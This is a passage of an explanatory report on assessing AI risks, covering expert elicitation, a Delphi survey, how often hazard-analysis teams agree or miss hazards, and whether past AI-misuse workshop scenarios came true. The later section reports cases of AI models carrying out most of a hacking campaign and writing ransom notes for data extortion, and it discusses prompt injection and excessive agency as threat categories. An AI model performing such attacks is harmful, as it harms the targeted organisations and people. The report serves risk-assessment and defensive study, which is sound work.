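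| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Within each group, most experts gave similar estimates for the hardest puzzle, but the two groups were more than 30 percentage points apart. At least one group must have been far from the truth, so agreement within a group does not show that its estimate is accurate.

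The discussion seems to have contributed to this. On the fourth puzzle, first estimates ranged from 40% to 60% in group A and were 32% and 35% in group B. After five minutes of discussion, group A's estimates had narrowed to between 55% and 60%, and both members of group B said 33%. The gap between the two groups' averages had grown from 18 to 25 points. On the last puzzle, one member of group B wrote that, after the discussion, they should pay more attention to whether the task resembled a real network than to how hard it was. The five final estimates may therefore be closer to two opinions than to five.

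The groups disagreed about how much a model that could solve the puzzles would help criminals. Group A argued that it would help a great deal, because the puzzles are hard and many criminals have limited technical skills. Group B argued that real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems, unlike an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Experts also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some experts felt drawn to raise their estimate with each new puzzle simply because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

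In the second study, Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and asked a human panel about one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. The model had ten factors and used five puzzles for each, so an expert had to provide 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. That came to 200 numbers per expert, four for each estimate, and the experts went through the process twice. The researchers write that such an exercise takes weeks or months. To reduce the work, they did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. For the other eight attacks, they used language models as simulated experts.

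The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the puzzles became harder. Part of the reason may be that probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 100%. Some answers also suggested fatigue or misunderstanding. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently overlooking that value, and another gave the same answer for all five puzzles.

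The researchers could not calculate a calibration score like Cooke's without known answers, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people who know they are in a minority perhaps should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. It gives some indication of how experts respond to disagreement, but Murray and colleagues note that all of the experts might be far from the true value.

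Disagreement also affects how to read the result. In the panel's estimates of the total loss with AI, a few very high values pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A manager told only the average would have a poor idea of what the panel considered typical. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### The 272-expert Delphi

Saeri and colleagues asked a much larger panel a broader question: which of 24 kinds of AI risk are the most severe? They recruited 272 people from 37 countries through a database of specialists, recommendations from participants, a public form and professional networks. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people contacted directly or through recommendations, 163 completed the survey.

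The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. In later rounds, they could see charts of the group's answers and other people's comments before deciding whether to change their own answers. The survey filled in their earlier answers automatically. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so a stable answer in the last round doesn't necessarily mean that the expert reconsidered it.

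Each expert judged two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies continue their present practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks that the panel considered most severe under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
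|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, participants put the chance of causing a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five remained above 10%, including environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering participants, who may therefore have had quite different policies in mind. The largest reductions were for risks that had started high, perhaps because these risks are easier to reduce or simply because they had further to fall.

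A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to democracy or privacy. These thresholds equate one death with $100,000 in losses, a fairly modest sum. An expert thinking of money could therefore reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths, even if they agreed about what would happen.

The 24 figures also cannot be combined into an overall probability without knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same catastrophe would count under all 18 risks, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the overall probability and warn readers not to infer it.

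For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Doubling the panel would narrow the interval by about 30% without giving any expert better evidence. The interval also doesn't show how much individual experts disagreed, and they disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

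It also does not correct for a bias that the whole panel shares. Many participants volunteered, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues found their figures broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard 2% and 20% are also consistent with each other.

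### Are such numbers better than words?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) argues that numbers make it easier to learn from mistakes. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cybercrime is hard to prove wrong. If an analyst predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly damage hardly changes, somebody can look for the error. Numbers also let regulators set limits. In the United States, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

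Numbers can also help people see what they disagree about. In the SaferAI pilot, both groups might have agreed that a very capable model would "help" criminals. Only the gap between 38% and 70–75% made it obvious that they disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real work, which researchers can investigate.

The objection to attaching probabilities to scenarios is that readers will trust the figures more than the evidence allows. At Jackson and colleagues' workshop, participants doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the data were so poor. A model with many steps can seem more accurate than it is, even though a small change in a poorly supported assumption may alter the result considerably. The totals also leave out every scenario the modellers did not choose, so they may be closer to a minimum than to a full estimate.

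In the Delphi study, a caution about the percentages gets lost. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that the percentages summarise expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is only a convenient reference level. Later, they write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and they cite American guidelines for dams. Dam engineers can draw on records of floods and past failures, so a 10% estimate from them means something different from one based on the panel's opinions.

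A common reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose the small company expects one ransomware attempt a year, a successful attack would cost it €2 million, and a better backup system costing €20,000 a year would prevent that loss. The system is worth buying if the attempt has more than a 1% chance of success. A manager who declines to buy it because the danger seems "low" has acted as if the chance were below 1%, perhaps without noticing. Writing the figure down at least lets a colleague question it.

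This is a good argument for stating a number, but it doesn't make the number accurate. Of the two experts at the start of this section, the one who estimated 0.8% would advise against the system, and the one who estimated 6.3% would recommend it. Reporting their average of 3.5% would hide that the decision depends on which expert the company believes. If the system cost only €10,000, both would recommend it, and the company could buy it without settling their disagreement. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that rough estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards, while a claim that a risk is below some limit needs cautious assumptions and an upper bound. At €20,000, the company would do better to have a red team try the four steps on a copy of its network than to ask the experts for another round of estimates.

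## Do different teams find the same hazards, and how many do they miss?

A company that hires one team to list hazards can't tell how different the list would be if another team had written it. Researchers have given the same system to several teams and compared their lists, or scored each list against an answer key. Nearly all of these studies concern hospitals, chemical plants and ordinary software. They suggest that different teams' lists overlap less than a manager would probably expect, and that analysts often miss more than half of the items in the answer key.

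### Two hospital teams

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. In 2009, each team separately carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high. The researchers invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers, and 14 took part.

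The teams described the process in much the same way, and a researcher who followed staff on the wards saw the same main steps. They agreed on much less after that, as the figures in Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, show:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes of failures | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
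| Sum of all priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

Together, the teams listed about 83 different failures, and only a fifth of these were on both lists. They also disagreed about which five were the most urgent. A priority number is the product of three ratings, so small differences in the ratings produce larger differences in the number. If the second team had given every rating just under 1.6 times as high as the first team's, its total would have been almost four times as high, as it is in the table. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Ashley and Armitage, 2010) found considerable disagreement about scores even within a team, and showed that the order of priorities can depend on the scoring procedure.

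Some of the difference may be real, because different things may go wrong at the two teams' hospitals. But this is unlikely to explain most of it, because both hospitals belonged to one trust, used the same drugs and followed the same main steps. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, concluded that FMEA helps a group to understand a process but is not a valid or reliable way to identify failures or score them.

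To see what both teams had missed, Shebl and colleagues checked the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route and seven were omitted doses. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although staff reported them more often than any other failure.

The first column of an STPA table, "not given", would have prompted the teams to consider a missed dose. They could also have found it in the reports already in the trust's database. Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams use such records as well as their own experience, but teams can seldom use such records for an AI system before its release.

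### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

The European ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) gave a result that is, at first sight, more encouraging. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from safety authorities, consultancies, research institutes and a university analysed the same plant. The plant stored ammonia, a poisonous gas, in a refrigerated tank with a capacity of 15,000 tonnes and in ten much smaller pressurised tanks, and was supplied by pipeline, ship and truck. The teams received the same documents and shared one site visit and a long question-and-answer session.

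Each of the seven teams chose its own way of looking for hazards. Some used HAZOP or similar methods, some worked backwards from an accident to its causes, and others divided the plant into areas and went through checklists. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

This was probably easier than the hospital teams' task, because teams are unlikely to overlook a burst tank at a plant that consists mainly of tanks and pipes. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that applying the result to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them. For example, two teams can agree that a tank may burst while one of them overlooks the faulty valve that would cause it.

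Agreement therefore depends partly on how specifically the teams describe each hazard. Two teams studying the email assistant from the first section would probably both write that a stranger might obtain the contracts. They would be much less likely to both think of a log of old summaries that a supplier's support staff can read. A claim that two analyses "found the same hazards" means little unless readers know how detailed the entries were.

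The teams' estimates of how often accidents would happen were much further apart. For the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, one team's figures implied a break or disconnection about once in 480 years, and another's about once in 6.7 million years, a 14,000-fold difference. For a major leak from the main feed pipe, the highest estimate was 26 times the lowest. Some teams used different databases of equipment failures, and some took different numbers from the same database. They also made different assumptions about the plant. One team counted 10 metres of the feed pipe as a possible source of leaks, and another counted 1,000.

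Despite these gaps, the six teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were more likely. All six put the sudden rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events, and four put a break at the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely events and the ship's arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting safeguards ignores how strong each one is, and three that often fail may protect a plant less well than one good one.

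So the six teams may have agreed on the order partly because they used the same method. A plant manager could reasonably use the ranking to decide what to inspect first, but would have little reason to trust any one team's figure for the truck arm.

### Students with a catalogue in their hands

An examiner needs a reference list of hazards to count the ones that every team missed, because comparing teams with each other doesn't reveal them. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen used such a list in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* to test STRIDE, a method that checks each part of a data flow diagram for up to six types of threat.

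Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, 41 students worked in 10 teams. They had three lectures, a four-hour laboratory session and about ten days to finish the work at home, and the teams recorded an average of 25 hours each. They used STRIDE's published catalogue of threats, which is organised as trees that branch from general threats to more specific ones.

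Scandariato and Wuyts wrote the answer key by going through the catalogue and deciding which threats applied to the newspaper system. A team received credit for a kind of threat by giving one correct example, even if the same threat affected a dozen other parts of its diagram.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 16 |
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average precision | 81% | 76% |
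| Average recall | 36% | 31% |

In the first two years, teams found an average of 21 correct threats, missed 39 and listed 5 incorrect ones. Results ranged from a team that found 8 threats and missed 52 to one that found 53 and missed 2, though that team also made the most mistakes. In the third year, the system had controls on who could log in and what they could do, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

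A recall of 36% is low for people who had the catalogue in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting, and thought the number of threats had overwhelmed the students, especially for denial of service, where the catalogue offers up to 20 branches. Spending longer did not reliably help. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. The teams that found the search for threats hardest tended to find more of them, which suggests that a group's satisfaction with its workshop is a poor measure of its results.

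Professionals might do better. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) notes that studies of threat analysis by experts have reported very accurate results, but an accurate list can still miss threats. In the paper's own experiment, 45 master's students analysed a home monitoring system by checking either each part of the diagram or each interaction between parts. These two versions of STRIDE did not differ significantly in precision or in correct threats per hour, but the data did not show that they were equivalent either. The original 2018 experiment had found a significant difference in recall, which is the result that most needs a second test for safety, but the replication did not measure recall.

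### STPA and two other methods

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues ran a similar test of STPA in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, comparing it with two other methods for analysing a whole system of people and machines. In EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links), analysts consider what would happen if links between people, tasks and information broke. Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) also covers "emergent" risks, which arise when risks in different parts of a system interact.

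Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions, so the researchers could measure whether people agreed with their own earlier analysis, which ought to be easier than agreeing with somebody else's. The researchers also compared the participants' analyses with an expert standard.

In a related paper on Net-HARMS alone, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four possible outcomes in one number. A risk can be on both the participant's list and the expert's (a hit), only on the participant's (a false alarm), only on the expert's (a miss), or on neither (a correct rejection). The formula is:

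(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √(all risks the participant listed × all risks the expert listed × all risks the participant left out × all risks the expert left out)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The team from the first section listed 12 hazards, including 9 of the 20 on the answer key. If the team and examiner had both chosen from a form with 100 possible risks, the team would have had 9 hits, 3 false alarms, 11 misses and 77 correct rejections. Its score would have been (9 × 77 − 3 × 11) ÷ √(12 × 20 × 88 × 80), or about 0.51. A team can therefore get a middling score with a recall of only 45%.

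Hulme and colleagues found weak to moderate reliability and validity for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. STPA produced the most risks but was not significantly more accurate. This is another reason for caution about the Norwegian railway workshop, where the thesis credited STPA with an advantage because it had identified more risks.

In the thesis *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, Sadeghi found that researchers do not usually validate hazard analyses and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it. Sadeghi proposes 15 tests for checking an STPA analysis step by step. STPA experts liked the proposal in interviews, but nobody has yet shown that analyses that pass the tests miss fewer hazards.

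### Does it help to combine several lists?

If teams miss different hazards, a company can miss fewer by hiring several teams and merging their lists. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that pooling analyses helped with Net-HARMS. They compared the work of two groups of participants with an expert analysis that Dallat and Salmon had written and specialists had reviewed. Individuals in both groups performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' analyses, and they concluded that the pooled analyses had high validity.

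Pooling teams' lists can't lower recall, because the merged list keeps everything on the separate lists. How much it helps depends on whether the teams miss the same threats. The table assumes that every team has the 36% recall of the STRIDE students. In the middle column, each team has a 36% chance of finding each threat, independently of the other teams. In the last column, no team can find 40% of the threats, and each team finds 60% of the rest. All the figures are illustrative.

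| Number of teams | Combined recall, no shared blind spots | Combined recall, 40% of threats invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 74% | 56% |
| 5 | 89% | 59% |

Nobody could tell from a single team's score which column applied. In the last column, the second team is still well worth the staff time, but the fourth and fifth add almost nothing. According to figures Westgard quotes, a typical FMEA in healthcare takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half.

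Merging the teams' lists also combines their false alarms. If five teams each add four, and no two are alike, someone has to review all 20. A company could keep only the hazards that at least two teams found, but it would discard the unusual ideas it had hired extra teams to get.

A study can also keep the same people and change the method. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues did this in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, with three one-day workshops of eight or nine people from the mining industry. The participants studied driverless trucks, automated underground cutting machines or a remotely operated coal plant. They spent 75 minutes on each of four methods: a general search for hazards, a form of FMEA, a method that considers how people might respond to a situation, and STPA.

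Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was effective alone and that combining parts of several might work best. They based this largely on participants' opinions and a comparison of what the workshops produced, with no known list of hazards to check against. Participants also used STPA last in the day, when they were tired but had already spent hours discussing the same machines. It is still plausible that a method built around equipment failures and one built around human decisions would draw attention to different things.

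### Three methods with the same gaps

Methods can also be too similar for this to work. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods to a real system similar to the email assistant. It reads customers' emails and attachments, and language models help to process them and write market reports.

All three methods date from 2024. The AI-as-a-Service framework adapts STRIDE to data, models and their surroundings. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds prompts and pre-trained models to the usual diagram and draws on public catalogues of attacks, including MITRE's *ATLAS*. The researchers used a list of the ten main security risks for language model applications as an answer key. Practitioners had compiled it for OWASP, a software security organisation.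 One of the ten risks did not apply to this system.

| Risk on the OWASP list | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoning of data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading the system) | Found | Found | Found |
| Weaknesses in outside suppliers' components | Missed | Missed | Missed |
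| Unsafe handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom to act) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaks of the system's hidden instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The best two methods covered four of the nine categories, and using all three would still have covered only four. The missed categories include excessive agency, the main problem with an assistant that can send mail to strangers without approval. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues observe that the methods did best on attacks through a model's inputs and worst on risks that involve suppliers, people or the wider system. A likely reason is that all three draw heavily on the same research into attacks on machine learning models.

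The same researchers carried out all three analyses and decided which findings matched which category. They left a category blank when the match was unclear, so they may have missed some partial successes. The study also covered only one system. Still, a company that ran all three methods might well take agreement among them as a sign that the analysis was nearly complete.

Seven members of the system's development team read a report on the results and found much of it useful. One said that they would not have caught leaks through the cloud service by themselves. A small company can therefore still learn a good deal from a method that covers 44% of a list. The developers gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding threats that involve people, which fits the gaps in the table. But they had seen the methods' scores on the OWASP list before they answered, so their opinion is not independent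 evidence.

### Who wrote the answer key?

Most of these scores depend on a list that experts wrote, and the experts may have overlooked the same hazards as the people they were scoring. Hazards that both groups missed don't lower the score, so a team's true recall can be well below its score.

Someone who thinks of a hazard missing from the key may even lose marks for it. In the STRIDE study, a threat counted as correct only if the examiners could clearly relate it to the published catalogue, so a real but entirely new kind of attack would have counted as a false positive. The two examiners disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they graded, which shows that they applied the key consistently but not that the key was complete.

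Dallat and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking specialists to re-examine the false alarms. The specialists judged that some might be credible risks, so participants who had performed poorly as individuals may have noticed risks that the expert analysis left out. This check takes little effort compared with the study itself and would improve almost any test of this kind, but it can only recover hazards that at least one participant wrote down.

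The hospital study shows how much an outside source can add. Besides searching the incident reports, Shebl and colleagues sent the two teams' results to 56 healthcare professionals who had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One said that the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age. As far as the paper reports, none of the three noticed that omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, were missing from both teams' lists. Checking the lists only against these doctors' judgment might therefore not have revealed that gap.

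Incident reports have other weaknesses as a check on a team's list of hazards. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic review of patients' records. In another, voluntary reports covered 1% of prescribing errors. Staff may also report some failures more readily than others, since a missed dose leaves a gap on the patient's chart, while a dose slightly too high for the patient's weight may go unnoticed. So the reports can prove that a list is incomplete, but a list that covers every report may still have large gaps.

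An advantage of the OWASP list is that its compilers had no part in the comparison of the three methods. But it too contains only risks that specialists already know about. A blind test, in which the examiner knows of a real vulnerability or accident and the analysts do not, reduces the dependence on expert opinion, but only for the cases the examiner has chosen.

### Estimating what everybody missed

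A company with two independent lists of hazards can estimate how many hazards both lists miss. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a later catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose one team lists 20 hazards for the email assistant, and a second team lists 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second team has found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it found half of all the hazards, and it found 15, there should be 30. In general:

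estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

The two teams together have listed 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, which leaves about 5 that neither team has found. The company can't tell from this estimate what those hazards are, but it can use the estimate to help decide whether to keep looking.

The estimate depends on how someone matches the lists. "The assistant sends a file to the wrong person" and "the assistant confuses two suppliers with similar names" could be one hazard or two. With 12 matches instead of 10, the estimated total falls to 25, of which the teams have found 23 and missed 2. With 8 matches, the total rises to 37 or 38, and the teams have missed about 10. It would therefore be sensible for two people to match the lists separately and calculate a range.

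False alarms make the estimate of the total number of hazards too high. Two teams rarely make up the same non-existent hazard, so false entries lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. Analysts should remove them before estimating the total.

For the two hospital teams, the formula gives (50 × 50) ÷ 17, or about 147 failures. The teams listed 83, so they would have missed about 64. This estimate is rough because the lists may contain false entries and the teams may have described the same failure in different words. If they had actually shared 25 failures, the estimate would be 100, with 25 missing. Either way, the small overlap was a sign that the lists were far from complete, even without three years of incident reports.

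The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than one it missed. This is rarely true, because some hazards are obvious and others are obscure. Suppose the assistant has 40 hazards, and neither team can spot 10 of them because nobody on either team knows how suppliers handle old data. The teams find 20 and 15 of the other 30, with 10 in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 30, which implies 5 unseen hazards, but there are actually 15.

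A milder difference has the same effect. If two teams each had an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy hazards and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones, each team would find about 18 hazards, and about 13 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be (18 × 18) ÷ 13, or about 25. The teams would have found 23 between them, so the company would think only 2 were missing. The true number would be 17, nearly all of them hard to find.

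For example, two of the three threat modelling methods, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, found the same four categories of risk. A company that treated them as two independent teams would estimate the total as (4 × 4) ÷ 4 = 4 and conclude that nothing was missing, although the OWASP list contains five more categories that apply.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams specialise. Security researchers and office clerks might each find most of the hazards in their own field and hardly any in the other's. Their lists would then overlap very little, so the estimated total would be very large even if the two lists together were nearly complete. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

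Teams in the same profession are more likely to share blind spots than to divide the work neatly. They have read about the same incidents, may have received the same draft diagram from the organisers, and are prone to the same psychological habits that make people overlook gaps. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The email company should worry about an estimate of 15 unseen hazards, but it shouldn't treat an estimate of zero as a reason to release the assistant. It would learn more if the second team had different members, such as the clerks who deal with suppliers every day, and did not receive the first team's diagram.

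## Have the scenarios and forecasts of past workshops come true?

Another way to check a workshop's scenarios is to compare them with later events. Few workshops on AI are old enough for this, but two are: one in Oxford in 2017 and one that University College London (UCL) organised in 2019. Of the eight scenarios checked below, five have happened in a general form, though usually without the details that participants imagined. The published lists from both workshops omit a misuse of AI that now has thousands of recorded cases.

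### Two workshops on the misuse of AI

The Oxford workshop had 36 named participants, mostly from universities, research institutes and technology companies. On the first day, they heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on neglected risks. They then split into groups to discuss scenarios, followed by defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible.

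*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is based partly on a workshop. It lists 19 kinds of attack, from automated hacking to fake videos of politicians, and considers only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, which means by about February 2023. The organisers wrote a draft, sent it to the participants and other specialists, and published the report a year after the workshop. They added research of their own, so readers can't tell which ideas came from the workshop.

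The UCL workshop lasted two days in February 2019 and had 31 delegates: 14 from universities, 10 from the police, defence and government, and 7 from companies. The organisers had collected examples of AI crime from research, news and fiction. Groups of four to six people rated these crimes, and any others they thought of, on harm, criminal profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. For each criterion, a group placed the crimes on a grid with room for one at either end and four in the middle. Delegates looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034.

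The organisers standardised the ratings, then added achievability to difficulty of stopping the crime, and harm to profit. The lower sum became the crime's overall score. If a crime scores 1.2 for achievability, 0.8 for difficulty of stopping it, 0.3 for harm and 0.1 for profit, the sums are 2.0 and 0.4, and its overall score is 0.4. An easy crime that does little damage therefore ranks low. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for 18 crimes. The grid forced groups to spread their ratings out, so a high rank means that delegates worried about a crime more than about the others. The rank does not give the probability that the crime will happen.

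### Eight scenarios and what happened

Anyone checking old scenarios already knows what has happened since and could easily pick the ones that came true. Choosing scenarios by a fixed rule makes this harder. From the Oxford list, the table includes the four entries that Brundage and colleagues illustrated with a short story. From the UCL list, it includes four of the six crimes of greatest concern: the first two that delegates rated highly achievable and the only two they rated relatively hard to achieve.

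| Workshop | Scenario | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | AI automates the deception of individuals | Yes |
| Oxford | AI automates much of the work of hacking | Yes, by 2025 |
| Oxford | Terrorists misuse commercial AI systems | Depends on what counts as an AI system |
| Oxford | States use automated surveillance against dissent | Yes, already by 2018 |
| UCL, highly achievable | Criminals impersonate people by audio or video | Yes, by 2024 |
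| UCL, highly achievable | Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | No publicly known case |
| UCL, harder to achieve | Attackers disrupt systems that AI controls | Depends on what counts as AI |
| UCL, harder to achieve | Criminals use AI for large-scale blackmail | Yes, by 2025, in a different form |

The best-known case of impersonation also fits the Oxford entry on deception. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals faked the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had written that chatbots might "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". The fraud happened about a year after their five-year horizon ended, but they had given no date for this possibility.

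The clearest evidence on hacking came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The company estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work. The ransomware epidemic in the Oxford group's story has not happened. In the story, criminals use AI to keep finding new weaknesses for a program called WannaLaugh to exploit. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each.

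A system similar to the one in the surveillance scenario was already in use when the scenario was published. In the scenario, a "predictive civil disruption system" flags a man who has complained about the government online and bought materials for a protest. In the same month that the Oxford findings appeared, Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a system that combined personal data and flagged people as potential threats. The police detained some of them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some of their scenarios were already happening on a small scale.

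Blackmail happened in a different form from the one the UCL delegates had in mind. They imagined software that searches many people's private data for embarrassing secrets and writes each victim a tailored threat. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, work out how much to demand and write the ransom notes. The delegates had also considered invented evidence. According to *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, blackmailers now make fake but convincing explicit images of children, though it is unclear how common this is. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, announced in *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) that reports of sexual blackmail to a service for young people had already passed the total for 2025, but the rise does not show how many of the cases involved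 AI.

The delegates' achievability ratings were a poor guide to which of these four crimes would happen. They rated driverless vehicles as highly achievable weapons, but there is still no publicly known case. They thought blackmail would be harder because it needs a lot of data and several AI techniques working together, but it happened within seven years. Four crimes are too few to judge the ratings as a whole, but a police force that prepared for the easiest crimes first would have wrongly put driverless vehicles ahead of blackmail.

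The Oxford stories have come true less often than the general entries they illustrated. In one, an assassin's cleaning robot joins a ministry's own robots, sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. Nothing like this is publicly known to have happened, and such a detailed story was unlikely to come true. A ministry could still have learned from it to check unfamiliar machines before letting them into the building, which would also help against other attacks.

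### A misuse that neither list included

Neither list includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The IWF, which runs Europe's largest hotline for reporting such material online, has monitored the use of AI since early 2023, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) reports that it found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. For still images, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 4,512 for all of 2025 and 6,310 for the first half of 2026. These increases may partly reflect how hard the hotline's analysts looked, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 3,443.

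While the Oxford group was writing, internet users began putting other people's faces into pornographic videos. Brundage and colleagues mention this as a sign that people may stop trusting what they see, and treat it mainly as a problem for public debate. It was also a strong hint that the technology could be used to make sexual images of children. None of the 36 participants was listed as coming from a child protection organisation, so perhaps nobody was there to point this out.

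That explanation works less well for the UCL workshop. Its delegates included people from the National Crime Agency, which investigates child abuse in Britain, and one of its sessions was about fake content. The organisers' initial list of crimes may have mattered more. Delegates could add to it, but they spent much of their time rating the crimes already there, and people seldom notice what is missing from a list. Delegates also tended to rank crimes against single victims below crimes that affect many people at once, so they put AI-assisted stalking near the bottom while acknowledging how much damage it does. Image generators have since made it possible to harm individual children on a large scale.

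### Why are scenarios hard to score?

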